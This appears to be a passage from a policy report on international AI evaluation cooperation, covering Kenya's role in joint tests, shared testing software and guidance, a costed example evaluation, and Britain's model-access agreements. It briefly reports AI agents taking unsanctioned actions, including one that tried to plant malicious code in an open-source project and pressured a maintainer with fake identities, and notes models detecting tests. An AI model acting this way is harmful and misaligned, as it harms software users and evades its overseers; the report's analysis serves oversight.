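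National income alone therefore does not explain who ran the models. It may still have mattered for Kenya. Canada was in the same position, but it may have preferred language work, while Kenya may have had no machine to use. The numbers are not enough to tell, because two members picked at random from the ten would include Kenya a fifth of the time.

Australia's record suggests another explanation. In late 2024 it had not committed to an institute either, yet it ran models in both later exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), a page on the second exercise from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency, CSIRO. For the third exercise, the department also drew on outside groups such as the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs. Australia could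 rely on domestic organisations before it had an institute. Kenya might do the same through a university or company with suitable hardware, though it would still need staff who could supervise the work.

### Whether participation keeps members dependent

Adan and colleagues conclude that countries given access without control can remain dependent on others. They say Kenya has a "control gap" that more resources on the same terms would not close. A bigger computing budget managed by Singapore, for instance, would produce more Kiswahili results without letting Kenya decide what to test next.

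Kenya's record fits this conclusion. Four non-lead members contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, and Kenya was the only one of them with no recorded model run.

But the same records show members moving into stronger roles. Six members have no recorded model run in the second exercise. The United States skipped the third, but three of the other five (France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office) ran models in it. So a member that starts by reviewing answers can later run models. These three may have been able to run models all along, since France had already contributed its own cybersecurity benchmark to the second exercise, so their progress does not show that the joint tests taught them how.

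Adan and colleagues also observe that in the third exercise the automated judges did worst on languages whose speakers had little control over the tools, including Kiswahili. They do not claim that the division of control caused the errors. The second exercise gives a further reason for caution, because its judge did worst in Japanese and well in Kiswahili, even though Japan helped lead the exercise and ran tests of its own.

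The link between infrastructure and independence follows partly from the definitions, as the researchers acknowledge. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so an institute that controls no infrastructure is bound to score low. The finding they regard as separate, that design authority alone never gave a project more than partial independence, also follows largely from the definitions. They define "partial" as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. Their stronger evidence is the record of who designed the tests and who ran them.

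That record has gaps. The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's, so Kenya may have run a model without the reports mentioning it. It is also unclear whether Kenya asked to run one and was refused, or was content to specialise. Seah and colleagues write that members split the hacking analysis "for efficient division of resources", which sounds more like convenience than exclusion. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants, which is the right way to find out.

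The label "extractive collaboration" also seems too harsh for Kenya's second role. It puts the institute in the same category as hospitals that supplied scans to a study in Spain, although Kenyan staff had written tasks and published their own analysis. Kenya gained some useful skills and was probably less dependent afterwards than if it had not taken part. But it still had no documented means of running its own tests, and a third round of reviewing answers would be unlikely to change that.

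### The case for central execution

It can make sense for one institute to run all the tests. Singapore used one platform for all ten languages, so members could compare the French and Korean results without wondering whether two laboratories had set up the model differently.

Running the tests centrally also takes fewer resources. CSIS warned that giving each member its own project could waste time and capacity, and put pressure on institutes that were not ready. In *Safer together*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, The Future Society argued that specialised institutes would compete less for scarce experts, and that members could accept one another's results instead of repeating every test. But it also warned that relying too heavily on a partner could be harmful if political tensions ended the cooperation. This is a practical concern because the American institute, which helped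 lead the pilot, was absent from the July 2025 exercise.

Members can get comparable results without a single operator. The three teams in the hacking strand each first ran the same standard test to check that their setups agreed. In the language strand, Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin while Singapore produced the main results. Kenya could have repeated the Kiswahili test in the same way. This would have cost more than relying on Singapore alone, but much less than testing all ten languages in Nairobi.

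Security is a better reason to limit who runs a test when the model is unreleased. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, advised against sharing such models across the whole network. Leaked technical details could help others build dangerous systems, and some members have weaker cybersecurity than the British and American institutes. Companies might also refuse to cooperate voluntarily with one institute if nine others would see the results. These are good reasons to restrict access to a model like Mythos Preview, but weak ones for a model like Gemma 2, which anyone can already download.

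### Tiers of membership

Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed sorting members into three tiers. Core members, with established institutes, would vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources. Associate members, whose governments had only begun work on AI safety, would join working groups and use some shared resources, but not vote. Observers, such as universities, companies and other governments, would contribute to particular projects. Kenya would probably have started as an associate member.

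CSIS recommended a similar division without formal tiers. The American, British and Singaporean institutes would do more of the work at first, while countries such as Kenya and Australia would contribute in specialised ways. Members that contributed more would have more say, and new members might have to show a minimum level of expertise. In the same paper, which Microsoft funded, CSIS also argued that the United States should aim to lead the network. Giving larger contributors more say would have favoured that aim, since the United States had one of the most developed institutes.

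The rule fairly rewards those who do the work, but it can also keep weak members weak. An institute that can't run tests contributes less, so it gets less say over the next exercise and has little chance of getting the role in which it would learn to run them. CSIS expected roles to change as institutes matured, and Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested joint funding for members that could not cover their own costs. Joint funding deals with the problem more directly, if it pays for machines and staff as well as travel to meetings.

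Australia's progress is another reason to be wary of fixed tiers. CSIS grouped Australia with Kenya in 2024, but Australia was running models by the next exercise. Tiers would work better if a country's tier could vary by subject. Kenya could then be a core member for fraud in Kiswahili and an observer for tests involving biological weapons, where weak security would be far more dangerous.

### Conditions for a better exercise

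Sumaya Nur Adan is the first author of both the 2024 proposal and the 2026 study, and the later work asks for more equal roles. In 2024 only core members were to lead working groups. The study now recommends that every participant lead part of an exercise, and it sets five conditions that outsiders can check against the published record:

| Condition for each participant | Kenya in the July 2025 exercise |
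|---|---|
| Leads at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote ten tasks but did not set the scoring |
| Has direct access to models and compute | Not met on the public record |
| Has written access terms that last several years | No published terms |
| Works with tasks that fit local risks and judges that organisers have checked in its language | Partly met: the tasks fitted, but the judges were unreliable in Kiswahili |
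| May publish separately and keep using the tests it helped build | Partly met: Kenyan staff were co-authors but had no documented right to reuse the tests |

The first condition could add a lot of work. If each of the nine participants had led a category as large as fraud, which had 77 tasks, every language team would have had to translate and review nearly 700 tasks instead of 156. But a category can be much smaller. Kenya could have led its existing ten tasks by deciding what counted as a pass and checking the judge's verdicts, with no extra translation.

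Direct access is easiest to arrange for models with public weights. Singapore could lend Kenya computing time for several years, but it cannot promise continued access to someone else's closed model. For closed models, the network would need an agreement with the developer, or at least money for Kenya to buy access as a customer.

Permission to publish and reuse the tests is easy to give, but it may conflict with keeping the models anonymous. The organisers could settle this by agreeing beforehand that each member may keep its own tasks and publish results for models it tests later. Kenya could then run its ten fraud tasks on a chatbot that Kenyans use and name the product in its report.

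## Shared test software and written guidance for small evaluation teams

To try its ten fraud tasks on a local chatbot, Kenya's institute would need software that sends each task to the model, collects and scores the answers, and keeps a record. The British and Singaporean institutes have both made their testing frameworks public, so it could use one of those without asking permission instead of writing its own. Several institutes added written guidance in June and July 2026. A small team can download all of this for free and still decide for itself what to test.

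### From a list of questions to a score

The British framework, Inspect, and the Singaporean one, Moonshot, do much the same job. An evaluator loads a set of items, such as questions with their correct answers, or picks a benchmark that comes with the framework. The software puts each item into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and handles errors such as a dropped connection. A scorer then checks the reply with a fixed rule or an automated judge. The software adds up the results and saves a log of the prompts, replies and scores.

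A competent programmer could write a crude evaluation framework fairly quickly, but its faults would show up later or not at all. For instance, if the program counted a dropped connection as a wrong answer, the model would look weaker than it is. Teams that share a framework share the work of finding such faults. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect since AISI released it in May 2024. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, because some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. AISI chose this example for its own announcement, but teams rarely abandon their own software without a good reason.

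Inspect also has a companion collection, Inspect Evals, with more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour. A team can run these without writing any tasks, and rerun them when a new model comes out.

The drawback of sharing tests is that a fault in one affects everyone who uses it. If five institutes run the same faulty test, they will get similar wrong results, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for programmers who contribute tests, includes a rule against one common fault, a mismatch between the instructions, the available tools and what the scorer checks for. The 2025 hacking task that gave the wrong name for a file had this fault.

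### What the Engineering Playbook adds

AISI's Engineering Playbook, published on 18 June 2026, covers five layers of equipment and working practices that support a test. "Evaluate" is the testing framework. "Isolate" keeps code that a model runs during a test away from real systems. "Connect" manages the traffic between researchers and the companies that supply the models, so that an institute can audit queries and control spending. "Run" provides researchers with machines, data and computing power. "Scale" hosts the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

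A team that only sends questions to a released chatbot needs the first layer and a little of the third, mainly a spending limit and a record of who sent what. It needs isolation once it tests agents that can run code, and it may never need a supercomputer. AISI expects teams to use only the parts they need, and it links to the code where it is public.

AISI also suggests that organisations could use all five layers as a plan for "building their own AISI". That seems optimistic for a small institute. With the plan, it would avoid some of the mistakes AISI made over two years, but it would still have to pay for the machines and hire people to keep them running.

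### The network's advice, step by step

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first joint guidance, *Best Practice*. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and score them automatically. It does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It also does not explain how to build a test or interpret the results. The guidance would not cover the network's own second and third joint tests, on safeguards and agents, or the Latvian authority's test of an image editor. The members plan to address agents next.

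For the tests it does cover, the guidance says evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. "Answering graduate-level science questions" is precise enough to test, while "scientific intelligence" is not. If the ability has several parts, they should measure each separately. For example, a model that fails a legal question in Kiswahili may not know the law or may not understand Kiswahili, and asking the same question in English would help show which.

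The network also recommends preregistration, which means choosing the experiments and drafting the report before work on the model begins. This is especially useful to a regulator, because a company can't accuse it of picking whichever test gave the worst result.

The evaluators then choose a benchmark. They should read some of the items themselves, check that the difficulty suits the models, and find out whether other teams have published results. They should avoid a saturated benchmark, on which all the best models score too highly to be told apart. They should also ask whether the questions have leaked into the models' training data, a problem known as contamination.

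To compare two models, evaluators must score both by the same rules. They should also use the same prompts if they want to know how two chatbots respond to a typical customer. If they want to know the most each model can do, they should give each one a prompt that suits it, because a prompt that confuses a model reveals little about its ability.

Other settings can change a score without the evaluators noticing. Answers may vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how the provider groups queries for processing. Two providers' versions of the same model can also differ in ability, for example because one provider has compressed the weights to save memory. The network therefore advises evaluators to record the provider, compare a few early results with published scores, and investigate any large difference before they continue.

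Elicitation proceeds by trial and error. Evaluators change the prompt or a setting, note what they changed and why, and see whether the score improves. They should use different questions for the final result, because a prompt tuned to one set of questions will probably do worse on others. The network counts tuning on the final test questions among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting aside two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

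Evaluators should try a small run before the full one to catch faults. They should keep complete logs of the model's answers and the judge's verdicts, and read some of them, especially those of failed attempts. The logs may show that a model misread the instructions or cheated by finding the answers online. Evaluators should also check a sample of the judge's verdicts against human ones. The final report should state the uncertainty. According to the UK AI Security Institute, members had earlier agreed that readers without technical training should be able to follow the main findings.

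A three-person team could not do all of this for every test, and the guidance offers little help in deciding what to leave out. The members say it is an open question which steps an evaluator with few resources should put first, and whether a version of a test that needs fewer resources still counts as good practice. For more on priorities, they refer readers to *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), which finds that regulators have little guidance on when an evaluation is worth requiring at all.

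### Starting from the decision

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation. Evaluators should first establish what decision the test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. They should then run a light test and go deeper only if it gives them a reason to. Their report should make the limits of the work clear.

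INESIA also plans to give evaluation tools to at least 16 French regulators that enforce the AI Act, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* (2026). French inspectors may therefore get software from a national institute that can also answer their questions. A Latvian inspector with the same legal duties would have to start with the public version of Inspect.

Most regulators make decisions about finished products. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains why a good benchmark score for the underlying model is not enough. A shop's chatbot may combine a strong model with out-of-date documents and invent a refund policy. Evaluators should therefore access the product the way its users do, with the same filters, tools and memory, but in a separate environment where a mistake can't trigger a real refund.

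The Singaporean institute also suggests two ways to decide what counts as a pass when no official standard exists. Evaluators can list failures that are unacceptable however well the product does otherwise, such as revealing a customer's medical records. For everything else, they can compare the product with its previous version, with similar products or with a person doing the same job. The second method suits a benefits office, which could give its own staff the questions it gives the product.

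### A worked example: 200 questions in Fang

Suppose Gabon's welfare ministry wants to know whether a released model can answer questions in Fang about welfare benefits. Its team consists of a programmer, a benefits officer and a Fang teacher, who have only black-box access to the model. They are unlikely to find a suitable public benchmark and will have to write their own questions. The network's guidance doesn't cover writing questions, but the Singapore AI Safety Institute advises covering every topic and level of difficulty, and wording the questions as real users would.

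The team begins with the decision. The ministry says it will use the model only if at least 90% of its answers are correct. For a light test, the team writes 50 questions, and the model gets 30 right, or 60%. The margin of error follows from the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of questions:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 50 questions the margin is about 13.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably no higher than 74%. That is far below 90%, so the team can stop. If the model had answered 44 of the 50 correctly, the interval would have run from about 79% to 97%, and a larger test would have been worth the money.

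A larger test would also make sense if the ministry had set a lower pass mark, such as 65%, which it might accept if a caseworker checked every reply before sending it. With 200 questions and a measured success rate of 60%, the margin is about 6.8 points, so the true rate could still be above 65%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, so with 800 questions it falls to about 3.4 points and the model clearly fails.

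The cost depends on several assumptions:

- The team writes 55 extra questions for experiments and tuning. Each question takes half an hour to write and check.
- The model answers each final question three times, because its replies vary. Two people spend three minutes each on every answer.
- Setting up the software, running trials, reading logs and writing the report take 80 hours. An hour of staff time costs $30.
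- The team also sends 400 trial queries. Each query uses 500 tokens for the question and 2,000 for the answer, at assumed prices of $5 and $25 per million tokens respectively. Prices differ widely between models, so a real team would use its provider's current list.

| | 200 questions | 800 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error at 60% | 6.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Queries, including trials | 1,000 | 2,800 |
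| Cost of queries | $53 | $147 |
| Writing and checking questions | 128 hours | 428 hours |
| Reading answers | 60 hours | 240 hours |
| Other work | 80 hours | 80 hours |
| Total staff time | 268 hours | 748 hours |
| Cost of staff time | about $8,000 | about $22,400 |

The smaller test would occupy three people for a little over two weeks, and the larger one for more than six. Staff time is over 99% of the cost of both tests, so even a tenfold error in the token price would not change the budget much. An automated judge could save most of the reading time, but the joint tests showed that such judges can be unreliable in some languages, so the team would first have to check the judge's accuracy in Fang.

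Testing agents costs far more per attempt. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, an average of $1.84 each. At that rate, the team's 1,000 queries would cost $1,840. A single run of GAIA, a benchmark for agents, can cost $2,829 on a frontier model.

The margins in the table hold only if the questions are independent. If the team wrote 40 questions and reworded each five ways, it would have 200 prompts but perhaps little more information than the original 40 provide. The margin could then be as wide as 15 points. Asking the same question three times doesn't help either, because it shows how consistent the model is, not how it would handle a benefit that the team forgot to include.

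The example also departs from the network's rule of thumb for dividing the questions. If the team kept only a quarter of its questions for the final test, it would have to write 800 to report on 200. If it wrote only 200, the final result would rest on 50 and the margin would again be 13.6 points. The network acknowledges in a footnote that the number of tuning questions usually matters more than the percentage. For a short question-and-answer test, about 50 tuning questions is a reasonable choice.

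### What to publish and what to keep back

In July 2026, ISED published the Canadian institute's advice on how much of their work evaluators should share. The advice favours openness by default. Evaluators should publish their purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest, so that other teams can repeat the test.

Readers also need the margin of error. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 is not necessarily better. The evidence is weak even if both models answered the same questions and the second got everything right that the first did, plus four more. If two equally good models disagreed on four questions, the same model would get all four right one time in eight.

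ISED makes exceptions for three kinds of material. Evaluators should not publish questions that contain dangerous knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks, or explain how they got past a model's safeguards. They should instead describe in general terms how they made and checked such material, perhaps with invented examples. They should also hold back many of their harmless questions, because developers may train later models on anything public. The Gabonese team could publish its method and 20 sample questions and keep the other 180 private to test the next model.

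This last exception makes it harder for countries to share tests, because if every team hides most of its questions, the next team has to write its own. ISED's answer is to give different audiences different amounts of detail. The public gets the general account, trusted bodies such as governments and members of the network can get more, and the developer may need the full findings to fix its product. Gabon could similarly share its 180 questions privately with Cameroon, where people also speak Fang, although benefits officers there would have to rewrite the answers to fit their own rules.

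The same approach leaves outsiders with the least information about the most dangerous abilities. Gabon is not a member of the network and would have to earn trusted status. Even members cannot count on receiving everything. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, deliberately withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

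### Where the documents stop helping

A team can follow every written step and still fail to notice that its elicitation was weak. The guidance explains how to vary a prompt, but a team cannot use it to judge whether it has tried hard enough. A low score looks the same whether the model lacks the ability or the evaluators gave up too soon. AISI has found that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate agents, especially newer ones, and that some frontier tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens. At the prices in the example, 100 million tokens would cost between $500 and $2,500, depending on how many the model wrote rather than read.

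An expert on call could help with a single test by reading the logs and pointing out that the model misunderstood its instructions or stopped early. But the next model may need different treatment, so an authority that tests models regularly needs staff who have worked with several in succession and can recognise when a score is suspiciously low.

Testing models on dangerous subjects requires experts in those subjects. A model's instructions for growing a pathogen may read fluently but fail in a laboratory, and a programmer cannot tell whether they would work. A biologist could judge a batch of answers in a few days, so this part of the work suits an expert pool. But the authority would still need secure storage, vetted staff and a supply of unpublished test questions, all of which take years to build up.

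An outsider can easily find some flaws in a benchmark. A tax lawyer who reads 50 questions about tax will notice wrong answers and ambiguous wording within a day. Contamination is harder to see because the questions may be good. One sign is that a model does much better on the public questions than on similar ones the benchmark's makers kept private, which is why ISED suggests using the private set as a control. A small team can make that comparison only if it has private questions of its own or a partner who will run the test.

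Nobody can yet tell reliably whether a model has recognised a test and changed its behaviour. Some models remark in their answers that the situation looks artificial, and evaluators should report this. But the network warns that a model may notice without saying so, and how to measure unspoken awareness remains an open research question. On-call experts and practised teams can't resolve it, but they can make a test look more like ordinary use. A crude request for a bomb recipe gives a model much more reason to suspect a test than ordinary questions about benefits do.

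Written guidance matters least for tests of unreleased models, because these require the developer's agreement. With that agreement, Inspect can send questions to an unreleased model as easily as to a public one. The developer will want to know that the evaluators can keep its secrets and finish in the short time before release. It might give a visiting expert access for one test, but a small institute that wants to see each new model early needs a lasting agreement or a partner that already has one.

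## The UK institute's agreements with Australia and Canada, and its access to models

A small institute that wants to see frontier models before release could partner with an institute that already has that access, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the obvious candidate. AISI published its test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Two weeks later, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). By mid-October Britain had signed a memorandum with Australia, issued a joint statement with Germany and renewed a partnership with Canada.

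The agreements with Australia and Canada are the closest AI institutes have come to twinning, because AISI has far more experience testing frontier models than either partner. But both agreements are loose, and in September AISI's access to new models came into doubt.

### What Britain agreed with Australia and Canada

Ministers signed the Australian memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: to share information on new capabilities, risks and ways of testing, to do joint research on measuring and managing risks, and to support the international network of institutes. Australia was still setting up its own institute at the time, so the UK would probably give most of the early advice.

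Staff exchanges are less certain. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the memorandum will "open the door" to them, while the Australian overview doesn't mention them. IT Pro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that the deal provides for them, a firmer commitment than either government described.

Britain and Canada announced their renewed partnership on 13 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will collaborate on technical standards and improve how they share information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports where appropriate. (The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.) They will also hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods,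 but they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

| | UK–Australia, May 2026 | UK–Canada, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information on capabilities and risks | Promised | Promised, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports |
| Testing methods and best practice | Promised | Promised, through regular exchanges |
| Joint research | Promised | Part of the 2024 partnership, not repeated in 2026 |
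| Staff exchanges | Possible | To be explored |
| Coordinated evaluations | Not mentioned | To be explored |
| Early access to models for the partner | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Named capability, date, budget and test of success | None in the public accounts | None in the public accounts |

The last row shows how these agreements differ from true twinning. Under their current terms, a few video calls a year would count as "regular exchanges". Suppose instead that Britain had promised to help Canadian staff run a cyber test on an open-weight model by the end of 2027, had set aside £500,000 for it, and had agreed that the Canadians would then test a different model without help. Both governments could tell in January 2028 whether the plan had worked.

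A similar agreement suggests that the UK's full memorandum with Australia may be no more specific than the summaries. In March 2026 Australia published the full text of the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*. It creates no legal obligations and requires no extra spending. Each side pays its own costs and can leave with six months' notice. The firmest terms are two deadlines, which gave the parties 30 days to name the officials in charge and 180 days to write a joint workplan. If the memorandum took effect on the day Australia published it, the workplan was due on 1 September.

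A workplan could sensibly name a skill and a date, because officials can change it without renegotiating the agreement. They would need to revise the target often, since tests go out of date quickly and a capability that ministers had fixed in May might have looked dated by December. That is a fair reason to keep the agreement itself vague. The British summaries of the Australian and Canadian agreements don't mention a workplan.

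### Exchanges and joint tests so far

In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the UK and Canada agreed to make arrangements for secondments and to share computing resources. AISI was to share its priority access to Britain's public AI computing facilities with the Canadian institute for joint research. The governments also planned to work towards a memorandum of understanding.

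Almost 29 months later they were "exploring" staff exchanges, and the announcement no longer mentioned computing. Most likely, few secondments, if any, had taken place. Some may have, and officials may now want a larger scheme, but governments usually advertise that kind of success when they renew a partnership.

The UK government reported that a Canadian delegation spent four days in Britain in July 2024 to learn about supercomputing, under a separate agreement on computing from earlier that year. In 2025 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, travelled to Australia to meet government leaders before the country opened its institute, according to The New York Times. A visit like hers can help a government decide what kind of institute it wants, but it can't teach anyone to recognise when a test has failed to draw out a model's full abilities.

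The clearest case of British and Australian staff testing models together is the hacking strand of the international network's July 2025 exercise. That was ten months before the memorandum, so if the new Australian institute runs good tests in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the memorandum contributed.

Canada has more to gain, since there is no record of its staff running a model in the network's joint tests. A coordinated evaluation could give them that experience, or it could repeat the same division of work with two members instead of ten. The public texts don't specify who would choose the tests, whose computers would run them or who would hold the agreement with the developer. If nobody raises these points, AISI will probably do all three, since it already has the tests, the machines and the contacts. Canada would do well to ask that its own staff set up and run one model from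 start to finish.

Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States was much more ambitious. The Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* mentions exchanges of expert personnel, and AISI describes an agreement to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. The American institute was the only partner whose access to models was comparable to AISI's. Even so, the agreement gave Britain little protection two years later.

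### AISI's access to models in 2026

AISI gets models early because developers agree to provide them. In October 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, some before release and some after (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Ministers rarely say which ones. When an MP asked whether other developers had matched the early access that Google DeepMind gave to Gemini 3, Narayan declined to answer for commercial and security reasons (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Outsiders therefore have to infer what access AISI has from its published results, official letters and leaks.

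In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview. In late July, it was testing agents built on two newer models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 test runs over four days, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. AISI found no resulting harm and published an account of the incident.

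In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release. The newspaper's sources described concern in Whitehall and at the institute (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI then confirmed the refusal in a published letter, saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the only confirmed loss of access was to Mythos 5.1.

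On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*), so the request is well supported, though neither the White House nor the companies confirmed it publicly at the time.

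It is less clear that the request explains the missing Mythos 5.1. Mint reports that Anthropic appears to have followed the request, but Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations. It might have limited access on its own out of caution, since earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its position again and withdrawn the request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

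Narayan named only one model, Google's Argon, and Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. His announcement is good evidence that AISI was testing a leading model in October, but it doesn't show that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. As The Indian Express points out, ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, so they didn't need to say exactly what they had regained. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

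Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days. That figure is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, and the real gap may have been longer. The first reports about Mythos 5.1 had appeared by 10 September, at least 31 days before the news of the American reversal. AISI's cyber results can go out of date in about a month.

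Britain has since offered its help much more widely. On 1 December, Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* quoted the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of AISI to other countries. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants an international agreement on AI safety. The announcement doesn't specify which countries would get help, what services they could ask for or how those services would be funded. Nor does it offer access to models, which AISI could not promise.

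### The partner at the end of the queue

A Canadian official who wants an early view of an American model now depends on AISI, the developer and the US government. AISI has to be willing to share what it learns, the developer has to give AISI the model and let it share some of those findings, and the US government has to not stop either of them. Canada has no formal say in these decisions, and its agreement with Britain doesn't bind the developer or the US government.

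Delay can do as much damage as a refusal. Suppose a developer finishes a model five weeks before release and the American review takes three of them. AISI would then have two weeks, which is enough for a test like that of Mythos Preview and might leave a week to warn Canada, if the developer agreed. If the review took all five weeks, AISI would get the model on the same day as paying customers, and Canada would get no warning before release even though the White House had refused nothing.

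Britain can at least argue for its own access to models. The Telegraph reported that Narayan lobbied for the reversal (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*), and developers have a reason to want AISI involved because its testers find weaknesses that the companies can then fix. Australia and Canada would have benefited from that lobbying only indirectly, yet they face some of the same dangers. In September Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, a few weeks after Australia signed its memorandum with Britain. Early information about how such agents behave in tests would clearly have been useful to the Australian government.

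The American institute is not an easy substitute for AISI. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and has about an eighth of AISI's annual budget. Two former officials said that the government had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Smaller countries could once read some of the institute's findings for free, so they now have one fewer public source and more reason to keep close ties with the UK.

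A partner keeps what it has already learned. If Australian staff know how to build a cyber range and judge whether an agent has made a sufficient attempt at a task, they can apply those skills to any model they can get, even when the US government changes its policy. A place in AISI's queue is worth much less because someone else can withdraw it.

### What AISI can safely pass on

Thurnherr offers a way to decide what the British and American institutes should share with the other members of the international network. Sharing could build agreement about risks, trust between institutes, and the partners' capacity to do useful work. She weighs these benefits against two main dangers: developers may stop cooperating if an institute spreads their secrets, and a leak may help criminals or rival states.

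She turns these dangers into two questions. Could the information include a company's proprietary material? Could a leak advance AI capabilities or harm national security? If both answers are no, the institute should share by default. If either is unclear, it should decide case by case. If either is yes, it should not share with the whole network for now, although it might still tell a trusted ally.

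| Information | What a partner gains | Main risk | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and lessons on running an institute | Fewer early mistakes | Slight | Share |
| Testing software such as Inspect | A quicker start | Slight | Share |
| Detailed methods, including ways to elicit dangerous abilities | The means to repeat a test | A leak teaches others to misuse models | Case by case |
| Results, once the model is on sale | Knowledge of products in use | Friction with the developer | Case by case |
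| Results before release | Early warning | Lost trust, or leaks to competitors and rival states | Trusted allies at most |
| Unreleased models, weights and trade secrets | Independent testing | Theft or leaks | Trusted allies at most |

Most of Britain's firm commitments to Australia and Canada belong near the top of this table, but Gabon can already download AISI's software and the network's guidance without signing anything. A memorandum is worth having for the middle and lower rows, where AISI must trust the recipient. The Canadian agreement covers some of what is in those rows through its Five Eyes channels, which would also make the agreement hard for other countries to copy. Kenya, for example, belongs to the international network but not to the Five Eyes.

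Bilateral sharing is safer than sharing with everyone because fewer institutes could leak the information. If each institute that held a secret had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be about 4% with two holders and about 18% with ten. This is a sound reason for AISI to tell Canada some things that it doesn't tell the whole network.

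Secrecy also limits what the recipient can do with the information. The memorandum between Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources and its Canadian counterpart excludes classified material, and both sides must generally keep other material confidential. Canada could use a secret warning to defend its own networks, but a regulator could hardly use it to penalise a company unless it reproduced the finding in a test it could describe publicly.

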